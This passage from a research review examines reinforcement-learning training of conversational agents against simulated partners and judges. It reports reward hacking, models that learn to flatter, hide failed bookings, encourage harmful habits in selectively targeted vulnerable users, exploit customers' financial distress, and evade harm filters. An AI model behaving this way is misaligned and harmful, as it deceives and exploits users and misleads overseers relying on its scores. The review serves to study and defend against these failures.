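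With GPT-4o as both partner and judge, the trained model scored 7.17 for goals on the hard scenarios and 8.31 on the full set. GPT-4o scored 6.97 and 8.19 when it took the trained model's place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.42) and a rival training method (8.41) scored higher on the full set, although the paper that reports these scores presents both of the trained model's results as the best so far. On the hard scenarios, Yu and colleagues acknowledge one higher score, 7.50, for the method in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025). They consider the comparison unfair because that model writes out its reasoning and uses more than 640 tokens per utterance. The trained model's lead over GPT-4o is also small compared with the variation between runs, since another table in the paper gives the trained model 7.39 with the same partner and judge.

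Yu and colleagues argue that the model must have learned more than it could from GPT-4o, since a model that only imitated GPT-4o could at best match it. Imitation alone would be unlikely to produce a higher score, but GPT-4o was also the judge, so a model trained to say what GPT-4o rates highly could outscore it without being more skilful.

The ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, are more informative. They used the hard scenarios, with the imitation-trained model as the partner. Imitation alone scored 6.76. Using the episode's final score as the reward for every utterance lowered this to 5.61. With only 100 training scenarios, the reward model may have learned which situations tend to end well and very little about which replies help. In principle the reward should work, because a model that predicts the final score from the history and the next utterance estimates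 the action value Q.

Training on GPT-4o's shares raised the score to 7.21 when the reward covered only the goal, and to 7.81 when it covered all three dimensions. The gain disappeared when GPT-4o labelled each utterance without seeing the rest of the conversation. The model trained on those labels scored 6.69, no better than imitation.

Rewarding only the relationship produced a goal score of 7.24, about the same as rewarding the goal itself. Being friendly may be a good way to get what one wants in these scenarios. GPT-4o may also score warm conversations generously on every dimension, which would make the dimensions less separate than they look. The choice of weights also matters more than Yu and colleagues suggest in the main text, where they write that it has little effect. In their appendix, doubling the weight of any one dimension lowered the goal score to between 7.05 and 7.41, losing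 at least two-thirds of what the extra dimensions had added.

On the full set, the score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 after reinforcement learning, and to −1.31 with one of the other weightings. The reward did not account for keeping secrets, and confiding in somebody is an easy way to become closer to them.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues bears on whether the skill is in the weights. They left the imitation-trained policy unchanged and used the reward model to pick the best of several possible replies before the policy spoke. This raised the goal score only from 6.76 to 6.85, whereas training the policy on the same reward model raised it to 7.81 without such help. Picking among replies is limited to what the policy already tends to say, but training can move it towards replies it would hardly ever have produced. The reward model is a modest kind of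 external help, since it doesn't simulate what happens next in the conversation.

### Other partners, other judges and human raters

Yu and colleagues checked for reward hacking by replacing the partner and the judge in turn. The table shows goal scores on the hard scenarios before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model brought in | As partner: before | After | As judge: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
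| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 7.39 | 6.76 | 7.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.88 | 7.64 | 7.19 | 8.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.00 | 6.38 | 6.83 | 7.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.71 | 6.06 | 7.35 |

They conclude that the consistent improvement rules out reward hacking. The gain was roughly a point with all four judges, which supports this conclusion fairly well. But the results with different partners don't support it. The gain was 1.48 points with GPT-4o, whose conversations supplied the training data, but 0.38 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.17 with Claude. With Claude as the partner, the average over all seven dimensions fell slightly, from 3.35 to 3.24. Much of what the model learned seems to be how to talk to GPT-4o and models like it.

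Human raters also saw less improvement than the judge did. Four trained annotators, who didn't know which model was which, rated 28 conversations for each method. GPT-4o scored the finished model 0.97 points higher than one trained by the *SOTOPIA-π* method (7.81 against 6.84), while the annotators scored it 0.48 points higher (5.89 against 5.41). Rewarding three dimensions instead of one raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.60 points but the annotators' by only 0.09, which is too small an increase to mean anything with 28 conversations.

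Length may explain part of the difference. The average utterance grew from 37 words after imitation to 77 after reinforcement learning, and conversations averaged 19.6 turns. Yu and colleagues present this as a good sign, because some trained agents end up giving terse replies. But Zhou and colleagues' human players needed only 17 words per turn to reach their goals. If language models in general score long, considerate answers higher, replacing one judge with another wouldn't reveal this bias.

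### A checklist for every turn

*SocialRL*, from September 2026, combines PPO training on whole conversations with a process reward at every turn. Wang and colleagues score each utterance on six dimensions: progress towards the goal, choice of tactic, care for the partner's feelings, staying in character, relevance, and general conversational quality. For each dimension, a Qwen3.5-35B model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria to fit that point in the conversation, then marks the utterance against them. An utterance that meets two of three criteria scores 0.67 on that dimension.

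The weights of the six scores change during the conversation. Coherence, character and rapport have the most weight early on, and the goal and tactics matter more in the middle. At the end, the weights balance closing the matter with staying on good terms. The same Qwen model classifies the conversation's stage and proposes the weights. Every turn receives a reward of 0.3 times its weighted score, and the last turn also receives a reward for the outcome.

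That arithmetic gives the checklist a lot of influence. Suppose each utterance earns a weighted score of 0.8, success is worth 1, and later rewards shrink by 5% per turn, as they do in the paper. Succeeding after five utterances is then worth 1.90 at the start of the conversation, and failing after ten is worth 1.93. The checklist does include items against padding and stalling, and success rates rose in practice, so the model evidently didn't just learn to be pleasant and fail. But the reward by itself gives it little incentive to reach the goal quickly.

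Wang and colleagues tested each model with four different partners on 259 held-out scenarios. A trained Qwen2.5-7B reached its goal in 52.3% of conversations on average, up from 42.3% before training. The partner's goodwill, which the judge rated from −1 to 1, rose by 0.358 during conversations with the trained model, compared with 0.311 with the untrained one. The researchers' own versions of earlier methods did less well on the same data. Single-turn training in the style of *SOTOPIA-RL* reached 48.6%, imitation 47.4%, and ArCHer, which learns from outcomes alone, 41.6%, slightly below the untrained model. GPT-5.5, a much larger commercial model with no special training, reached 69.0%.

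The gains were less consistent on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios. With GPT-5.5 as the partner, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.18 to 5.54 out of 10 and a Llama model hardly changed. The other two models got worse, with Qwen3-8B falling from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma-3-4B from 7.05 to 6.22. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, besides responding rigidly to unexpected moves, the models compromise too readily and lose track of earlier details in very long dialogues.

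Three annotators checked the scoring on 100 dialogues. Their average ratings correlated with the judge's scores at 0.93 for the goal and 0.95 for the relationship, and with the checklist scores for 497 individual turns at 0.82. This is far closer agreement than GPT-4 reached in 2023. But a judge's scores can correlate highly with people's even if the judge is too generous to one kind of model. Wang and colleagues don't report separate human scores for the trained and untrained models, which is the comparison that exposed the problem in *SOTOPIA-π*.

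### Whether the strategy was taught or written in

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the reward removed or changed. All the results below are with GPT-5.5 as the partner.

| Reward used in training | Goals reached | Change in goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Outcome only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| Outcome and checklist, equal weights | 58.7% | 0.472 |
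| Outcome and checklist, preset weights for each stage | 60.4% | 0.487 |
| Outcome and checklist, best constant weights | 60.9% | 0.468 |
| Outcome and checklist, weights chosen at each turn | 63.3% | 0.516 |

The model learned almost nothing when trained on the outcome alone. Adding the checklist with equal weights produced over half of the total gain, and adjusting the weights produced the rest.

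The researchers designed the reward around a strategy of building rapport first and making the request later, which they took from theories of group interaction and relationships published in 1950 and 1978. The results in the table suggest that the model did not simply learn this strategy. When trained with a preset schedule that stressed feelings early and the goal later, the model reached no more goals than when trained with well-chosen fixed weights. The improvement came when the Qwen scorer set the weights at each turn.

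So the strategy seems to have come largely from the scorer. It is five times the size of the policy, and at every turn it identifies what a good reply would do, such as make a concrete offer or acknowledge that the partner is embarrassed. After thousands of conversations, the policy does more of these things unprompted. That still counts as internalized strategy, but it is much closer to learning from a tutor than to discovering from results what works on people. The same is true of *SOTOPIA-RL*, in which training on final scores alone made the model worse and training on GPT-4o's ratings of each remark made it better. The cologne buyer is different because it learned from prices rather than from a judge's ratings.

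Wang and colleagues offer one dialogue as evidence of long-range strategy. Ethan has to get Benjamin, played by GPT-5.5, to take his turns faster in a board game without offending him. With the untrained model as Ethan, Benjamin apologizes for overthinking, Ethan tells him to take his time, and Benjamin then sets himself a one-minute limit. The judge scores this 0 because Ethan didn't bring about the limit. With the trained model as Ethan, Benjamin again starts by admitting the problem, but also suggests they "call a timer" if he stalls again. Ethan agrees and proposes a timer for the next turn, they settle on ninety seconds, and the judge scores this 1.

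The trained Ethan turned an opening into a firm agreement, which is a useful skill, but Benjamin had suggested the timer before Ethan spoke. The two conversations also started differently, so the untrained Ethan never had the same opening. A real slow player might not admit to playing slowly, in which case Ethan would have needed a strategy for raising the subject.

The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the reward. With the full *SocialRL* reward, the model trained with GRPO achieved 53.4% of its goals, barely more than the untrained model, and PPO scored 9.9 points higher than GRPO. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that a group average is a poor baseline for long conversations, but results from a different kind of reward favor PPO less clearly.

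### Rewarding how the simulated person feels

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used the simulated person's own account of their mood in place of an outside judge. Each simulated person has a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each of the model's replies, the simulator reasons about how the person would take it, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and writes the person's answer in that mood. The conversation ends when the person's goal is met, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

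The paper calls this reward verifiable because each change of mood comes with reasons that anyone can read. But a language model still decides the score, so it can't be verified in the way a sale price can. The design has an advantage over a judge that reads the transcript afterwards, because the mood affects what the simulated person says next and a clumsy reply therefore has consequences within the conversation.

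Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 13.3 on 100 test conversations about emotional problems, and 76% of them ended with the person's score below 10. The best trained version averaged 79.2, and 9% of its conversations ended below 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model in the comparison, scored 82.4. The trained model was weaker in everyday small talk, where training raised its score from 37.8 to 62.1. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.0 in small talk, although the trained model had beaten it by 16 points on emotional support.

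The best version was trained with PPO and wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Without the reasoning, PPO scored only 61.7. GRPO scored 72.0 with reasoning and 68.3 without, so PPO outperformed GRPO only when the model wrote out its reasoning. The large benefit from reasoning suggests that some of this model's skill comes from working out each reply, not only from stored habits of speech.

Wang, Ma and colleagues found that models trained with a more demanding simulated person did worse, even when tested on equally demanding people. The demanding version was more reserved and accepted 33% of the model's approaches, compared with 52% for the ordinary one. With written reasoning, the model trained with the demanding version scored 44.7 on the demanding test, against 59.6 for the model trained with the ordinary version. The researchers suggest that a beginner who is nearly always rejected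 gets too little feedback to improve. Firmness isn't always harmful, since Chawla and colleagues' negotiator learned to compromise from a stubborn partner, but that negotiator had already learned the basics from human examples.

The behavior that the reward teaches depends on what the simulated people want. During training, the model came to praise people and express deep empathy more often, while advice stayed rare. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the person believes they did nothing wrong and wants the other party to agree. Gently pointing out their share of the blame would probably earn a lower reward than taking their side. In other scenarios, the person wants help reflecting on what happened. The model therefore learns to find out what each person hopes to hear and say it, rather than to always agree, and this is often but not always kind.

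### The same model as partner, scorer and examiner

In *RLVER*, DeepSeek-V3 simulates a troubled person in both training and testing, and it also produces the reward and the test score. The rise from 13.3 to 79.2 shows that the trained model got better at earning high scores from DeepSeek-V3 in that role. Because no other model played the role, the gain could reflect general tact, adaptation to what this simulator scores highly, or some of each. The weaker results in small talk don't show which explanation is right, because those conversations covered a different subject with the same simulator.

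In the other studies, the overlap is less complete. *SOTOPIA-RL* used GPT-4o for its dialogues, its labels and most of its judging, but also brought in outside judges. *SocialRL* used Qwen3.5-35B to mark the checklist and a DeepSeek model to judge the results. But Qwen3.5-35B was also one of the four test partners, and on the main benchmark all four trained models made their largest gains with it. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gained 12.1 points with that partner and between 7.4 and 10.8 with the others. Training a policy on one model's scores might well make it better at persuading that same model. The pattern didn't hold consistently on the other benchmarks, so it may be a coincidence.

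*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* notes that three earlier training methods had been tested only on SOTOPIA and its hard subset. Wang and colleagues also tested their models on AgentSense, a set of scenarios drawn from film and television scripts that can involve several characters. The share of goals Qwen3-8B achieved there rose from 73.3% to 80.5%, which makes it unlikely that the models had learned only the kind of scenario they trained on. However, if the judge prefers a certain style of reply, that preference would also affect scores on the new scenarios.

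Human ratings are the best check available in these studies on the judge model's scores. In *SOTOPIA-π* and *SOTOPIA-RL*, which used people to compare models, the raters also found that training helped, but the improvement in their ratings was much smaller than in the judge's scores. The raters were reading conversations between two language models, so their ratings can't show how they would have responded if they had talked to the trained model themselves.

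## Experiments on how trained models exploit simulated people

In *SOTOPIA-RL*, training raised the judge model's scores about twice as much as it raised human ratings, so the policy had probably learned about the judge as well as about conversation. Reward hacking can exploit a quirk of the simulated partner, such as a phrase that reliably gets a concession from one language model, or a preference of the judge model, such as a bias toward long replies. It can also exploit a weakness that real people share, such as the wish to hear that they were right.

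Tricks that depend on a simulator's quirks or a judge's preferences don't work on people. A sales agent that learns them will sell less than the company would expect from its training score, and anyone who uses that score to estimate how dangerous the agent is will overestimate the danger. Tricks that exploit human weaknesses also work outside the simulation, so they make the agent more effective and more dangerous.

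Yu and colleagues replaced the partner and the judge in turn, which can expose a policy that relies on a simulator's quirks or a judge's preferences. An improvement that remains after both changes could come from real skill, from exploiting a human weakness, or from exploiting a flaw that language models share but people don't. Tests with people are needed to distinguish between these explanations.

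### Quirks of the simulated partner

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents that change orders, bookings and accounts in a database. The database rejects any change that breaks company policy. A fixed rule sets the reward by comparing the final database with the correct one, so an agent can't earn it just by sounding helpful.

Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent twice with a customer played by another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, once with the customer's temperature at 0.1 and once at 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model that picks one of two words 60% of the time at temperature 1.0 would pick that word 98% of the time at 0.1. A customer at 0.1 therefore gives nearly the same answer whenever the agent uses the same words, which makes a successful trick easy to find and repeat.

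The agent with the predictable customer learned faster and earned higher training rewards. But on the retail tasks in τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, its score with GPT-4.1 as the customer peaked around training steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply, while its score with DeepSeek as the customer stayed high. The agent trained at temperature 1.0 earned lower training rewards, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or kept improving, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

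Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent had found phrasings that drew extra hints or favorable replies from DeepSeek. They describe the result as a loss of true competence, but the steady score with DeepSeek suggests that the agent could still operate the database and had only become worse at getting what it needed from a different customer. A verifiable reward keeps the scoring reliable, but it can't stop the policy from adapting to one partner's habits on the way to a correct result.

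The same problem affects how to read the study's main result, a rise in success rate on τ²-Bench from 40.7% before any training to 79.5%. The researchers used the safer temperature of 1.0 for this agent, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. As in *RLVER*, part of the gain may therefore be specific to that partner.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often go along with the policy's mistakes, so the policy can learn to win their approval without completing the task.

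### Preferences of the judge model

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) gives an unusually clear list of tricks that raised a judge's scores. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The judge, which used the same Qwen model, compared each prediction with the person's real reply and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information in that reply.

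The policy learned to write very long replies, reaffirm details of the conversation for no reason, ask needless clarifying questions, and repeat recent lines word for word. It also put several alternative replies in parentheses. Some of these tricks probably follow from the scoring rule, since a long reply is more likely to include everything the real one did, and offering alternatives gives more chances of a match.

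The judge's score rose throughout training, reaching about 1.8 out of 2 when the policy wrote out its reasoning first and about 1.4 when it didn't. Two annotators then compared the models' replies with the real ones for 100 conversations, without knowing which was which. The original model had a win rate of 36.5% against the real replies, while the models trained on the judge's scores won no comparisons.

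Training also lowered the probability the model assigned to people's real replies. The average log-probability, where higher is better, fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without written reasoning and to −10.2 with it. Part of that fall may occur because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model on a few replies and make all others less likely, so the annotators' choices are stronger evidence. A version that also reasoned first, but was rewarded for making the real replies more probable, reached a win rate of 49.75%, so reasoning wasn't harmful in itself.

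Gandhi and colleagues report that all the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use in training. But the policy had found these tricks by trial and error against Qwen, and training against Claude would have rewarded whatever worked on Claude. We don't know whether tricks that work on Claude would be rarer, or only harder for the researchers to notice.

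### Weaknesses that people share

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of a model learning to exploit weaknesses that people plausibly have. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, to win the approval of simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the trained model did |
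|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encouraged it |
| Booking assistance | Can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claimed success, ignored the failure, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Left out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

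A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The program treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and ignored the rest. It trained the policy on these examples with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples. The updated policy then held new conversations, and the process repeated.

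Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell, and the trained model called the plan clever. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The four settings differ in how likely the tricks are to work on real people. The trick in booking assistance is the most likely to work, because even sensible users can't notice a failure that the software hides from them. They would discover the lie later, but only after giving a rating. The trick in therapy talk depends on users rewarding encouragement that will harm them, which most people surely don't do.

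Williams and colleagues therefore repeated therapy talk with a mixture of users. The model saw a short profile of each user. Vulnerable users had traits such as trusting the chatbot too readily, while the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The selection of examples may help explain this, because if vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, they could in principle supply about a third of the top sixteenth of examples.

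The model could also learn whom to target from profiles that didn't describe anyone as gullible. In another version, vulnerable users liked red or had red possessions, and the others preferred blue. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned from the original profiles, perhaps because describing someone as gullible had made it more careful. Real people who like red are presumably no more vulnerable than anyone else, so this cue was specific to the simulated population. A policy can combine a cue like this with a tactic that would work on some real people.

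Two other versions of the experiment bear on whether the model learned strategy. In one, users' messages gave only faint clues about who was vulnerable. The model struggled to tell vulnerable users from others in one-turn conversations but did so easily in two turns. In the other, vulnerable and other users began with identical messages, so the model had to rely on their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. The model had learned, without an external planner, to adapt to what a partner revealed, but these figures don't show that it chose its first message to draw that information out.

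Half the users in these versions were vulnerable. If only 2% were, and the model behaved harmfully toward each group at the same rates, about 13 of every 14 harmful conversations would be with people who disliked the behavior. The model would have to become more selective to earn a good score. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on the share of vulnerable users.

Williams and colleagues also examined the model's reasoning by asking a trained model to write in a private scratchpad before replying, which it had not done in training. The model almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's profile. It sometimes planned openly to manipulate the user for the user's own benefit. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", and they caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.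 An overseer who looked only for stated bad intentions would miss most of these cases.

The study's conversations lasted one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behavior was no more common, so the study is weak evidence about long-range strategy. No real users took part, and the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful action in action advice had a good experience afterwards. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users would have to give such feedback. That is a good answer for therapy talk, where the model found the minority, but it is less convincing for action advice, where the researchers built in the good experience.

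### What later studies add

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the four settings, leaving out booking assistance. Half the users were vulnerable, and the researchers measured how much more each model exploited them than it exploited the others.

In therapy talk, larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In action advice and political questions, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit warning, such as an instruction to act as a therapist or a profile that describes the user as easily influenced. They are also better at detecting when someone is seeking approval and at giving it. When Eshuijs and colleagues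 gave the chatbot in action advice the role of a therapist, larger models no longer exploited users more. The pattern came close to that of therapy talk only after the researchers also added explicit profiles and removed the differences in users' writing style.

The caution comes from safety training, not size. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users in therapy conversations about as much as the smallest chat models did. The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO with five replies to each message, so a model can learn a harmful reply only if one of the five is harmful. Williams and colleagues picked the best-rated conversations from a large pool, so rare harmful behavior could quickly become more common. If 1% of conversations in the pool were harmful and users rated those highest, they would make up 16% of the thumbs-up examples.

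In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar trade-off when they optimized models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Instructions to stay truthful didn't prevent this. Because language models played the audiences, the extra sales and votes may partly reflect how those models respond rather than how people would.

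Many models can exploit a person's troubles before any such training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden sales goal in their instructions. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to accept the voucher.

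Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the hidden goal; the exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used customers' distress or money problems to push it. Across the nine open models, saying money was tight made exploitation 10.4 percentage points more common than saying money was no problem. For most models, then, training on sales would only have to reward a tactic they already use.

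### What the defenses change

The best-supported defense is to make the simulated partner more varied or more realistic. Raising the temperature in *LOGIGEN* helped, but that varies only how one model expresses itself. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared deeper changes by training copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then testing every copy with partners it hadn't trained with. In the table, scores run from 0 to 100 and are comparable only within a column. The two simulators in the last columns learned from separate collections of messages that people had written to chatbots.

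| Partner in training | Tested with plain role-play | Tested with human-trained simulator | Tested with second human-trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Plain role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-play after a real first message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Human-trained simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with plain role-play was almost level with the best one when tested with its own partner, but nearly ten points behind with either human-trained simulator. People who tried it didn't prefer it to the untrained assistant. Adding personas to the role-play, such as an impatient user, closed much but not all of the gap. Using a larger language model for the role-play brought no significant gain, probably because more fluent messages aren't more like what people write.

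Only some kinds of variety in simulated users help. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) varied how much of the user's reply reached the agent, using fixed amounts, mixtures and a schedule that changed during training. The resulting agents served uninformative users no better than agents trained with informative users did. The reward depended on the missing information, so hiding it may have made the task harder to learn without teaching the agent how to cope.

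A more realistic simulated partner makes training more useful but not necessarily safer, because its weaknesses are also more realistic. Once the simulator no longer has quirks that are easy to exploit, the easiest way for the model to raise its score may be to flatter the partner or hide a failure, and both tactics also work on people.

A simulator trained on human messages can still go wrong when the policy steers a conversation away from anything in that training data. Suh and colleagues propose starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, which would leave fewer turns for errors to build up. They acknowledge that an assistant trained this way might never learn moves whose benefits come much later, such as asking a clarifying question. This approach would therefore weaken the long-range strategy that training on whole conversations is meant to teach.

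Checks in the environment are more reliable but address a narrower problem. They can void results that break the rules, but the results they allow may still depend on a partner's peculiar habits. Liu and colleagues' software prevented the cologne buyer from profiting from a sale below cost, but the buyer could still exploit a seller that conceded too easily above cost. The database in *LOGIGEN* enforced far more rules, and the agent still learned its customer's quirks.

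Scoring several qualities at once is supposed to make it harder to succeed by excelling at only one. Gandhi and colleagues' policy still exploited two criteria together, even though the researchers had chosen those two because judge scores agreed with human ratings better on them than on intention or style. A judge bias toward length may have raised both scores, as a bias toward warmth may have in *SOTOPIA-RL*.

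When a reward adds several scores together, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), which trains the simulated user instead of the assistant, multiplies the other rewards by a basic quality score of 0 or 1. A conversation that fails the quality check earns nothing, however natural it sounds. This prevents a policy from trading basic quality for other rewards, but the policy can still exploit flaws the check doesn't detect.

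Filters remove bad examples before the policy learns from them. Jiang, Shi and colleagues needed a filter to keep the conversation coherent in self-play, but filtering out manipulation is harder. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to reject harmful conversations and tried four versions of the filter, including one that used rejected replies as negative examples. The filters often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

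In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed much of this behavior, even though it had access to the failed booking and its instructions called hiding errors deceptive. In therapy talk, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that remained.

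General-purpose filters seem to struggle to detect exploitation. Jiang, Li and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish replies that exploited a customer's troubles from other sales talk, where guessing would be right half the time. Instruction-following models averaged at most 62% accuracy, while detectors trained for the task reached 79%. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data, so a model trained to get past a detector might learn to exploit vulnerabilities the detector hadn't been trained to recognize.

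Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data was less effective. Williams and colleagues raised the share of these examples to as much as 75%, but this did not greatly reduce harm in therapy talk. The trained models did score better on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). However, these tests had barely detected the effects of the harmful training before the safety examples were added, and they showed no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A developer who relied on them could wrongly conclude that the safety examples had worked.

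Stopping training early can limit the damage, but the reward is a poor guide to when to stop. In *LOGIGEN*, the reward was still high when performance with GPT-4.1 collapsed. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version of each model with the highest reward, as a developer probably would, and so picked versions that had learned to exploit users. Checking for harm only at the start of training isn't enough either, because one 4-billion-parameter model in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments showed no increase in exploitation for the first half of training, then a sharp rise to above the level of the smaller models.

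Testing regularly with a different partner would have caught the decline in *LOGIGEN*. But a developer who keeps whichever version does best with GPT-4.1 is also selecting for lucky results in those tests, so the final test needs a partner and a judge that were not used in training or in deciding when to stop.

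## Evidence from real people

Trials with real people are the clearest test of whether a strategy learned with simulated partners works beyond them, but researchers who train models on simulated conversations seldom run such trials.

### A self-taught negotiator meets people

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, ran one with Deal or No Deal, the game of dividing books, hats and balls. (The game's inventors had also tried their trained agents on people, in 2017.) Liao and colleagues varied how much each player cared about the other's result. With X as a player's own points and Y as the other player's, the reward was

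R = X + λY

At λ = 0, each player plays only for its own points, but both need a deal because they earn nothing without one. At λ = 1, the players share one total. At λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, kept the dialogues that scored above average, and trained the model to imitate them. They repeated this for ten rounds. They also recruited 60 online workers to play against the models and paid them for every point they earned.

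| | Own points, with its copy | Own points, with people | Shared points, with its copy | Shared points, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| Score after training | 5.8 | 4.9 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| Agreement before training | 6.8% | 13.3% | 6.8% | 32.7% |
| Agreement after ten rounds | 96.4% | 76.5% | 91.0% | 64.0% |

When playing for its own points, the trained model scored only 16% less with people than with its own copy, and in the shared game only 4% less. Training raised its score for its own points 14-fold with the copy and 6-fold with people, and its score in the shared game 17-fold with the copy and 2.5-fold with people. The multiples with people understate how well the training transferred. They are smaller mainly because the untrained model already did better with people, who could guide it in the shared game by suggesting what to propose.

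The weak starting point also makes the gains look more impressive than they are. Before training, the model often invented items or broke the rules, and it reached agreement with a copy of itself in only about one game in 15. GPT-4, with no training on the game, scored 4.3 and 8.8 when playing with a copy of itself.

Most of the improvement with people came from closing more deals. In the game where each player plays for their own points, dividing the score by the agreement rate gives about 6.0 points per deal before training and 6.4 after. The higher agreement rate alone would have raised the score from 0.8 to about 4.6. Liao and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a different analysis. Among games with people that ended in a deal, scores did not rise with more rounds of training (the correlation was −0.04). They attribute the gains to following instructions and inventing fewer items,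 not to negotiating strategy.

In the shared game, the score of 11.6 was a peak reached before the tenth round. Even perfect play averages about 15 points, so with the final agreement rate of 64%, the average score could be at most about 9.6. The score with people had therefore fallen, perhaps because the copies were adapting to each other. People also sometimes didn't finish reading the model's long messages.

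A model that could already play gives a better estimate of what self-play adds. The researchers first trained GPT-3.5 on 300 games between people, after which it scored 4.8 with human partners when playing for its own points. Two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7, a useful gain but far less than sixfold. After a third round, the score was 5.5.

Training failed in the strictly competitive game, although self-play has its best theoretical guarantees in two-player zero-sum games. The copies learned to agree with each other but did no better against GPT-4, and in early trials they routinely failed to reach agreement with people. Players have little reason to talk or agree in this game, since whoever would lose from a deal does better by refusing it.

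### What later negotiators have and haven't faced

Later research has used better training and stronger models, but has rarely tested the negotiators it trains with people. Bergemann and colleagues leave that to future work, and ask whether people respond to these strategies as other language models do. The answer matters for tactics such as calling an offer firm or final, which reinforcement learning made small models much more likely to do in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026). Such language rose from 3% to 23% of messages in haggling over second-hand goods, and from 2% to 43% in a job negotiation. A language model may concede when it reads "final offer", but a person may call the bluff or take offence.

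Chawla and colleagues tested their earlier negotiation models with people, who walked away less often from the model that had practiced with a stubborn simulated partner. This is some evidence that what a model learns from simulated bargaining can carry over to bargaining with people, though this model had learned to compromise.

Human trials of this kind are practical. For *PieArena* (2026), students in a negotiation course bargained with language-model buyers in class. They completed 89 sessions, and 92.1% ended in a deal. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes running many negotiations between models and using smaller human samples to correct the results. A study of trained negotiators could do the same if the human sample were large enough to show where people react differently from models.

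### How far simulated users are from real ones

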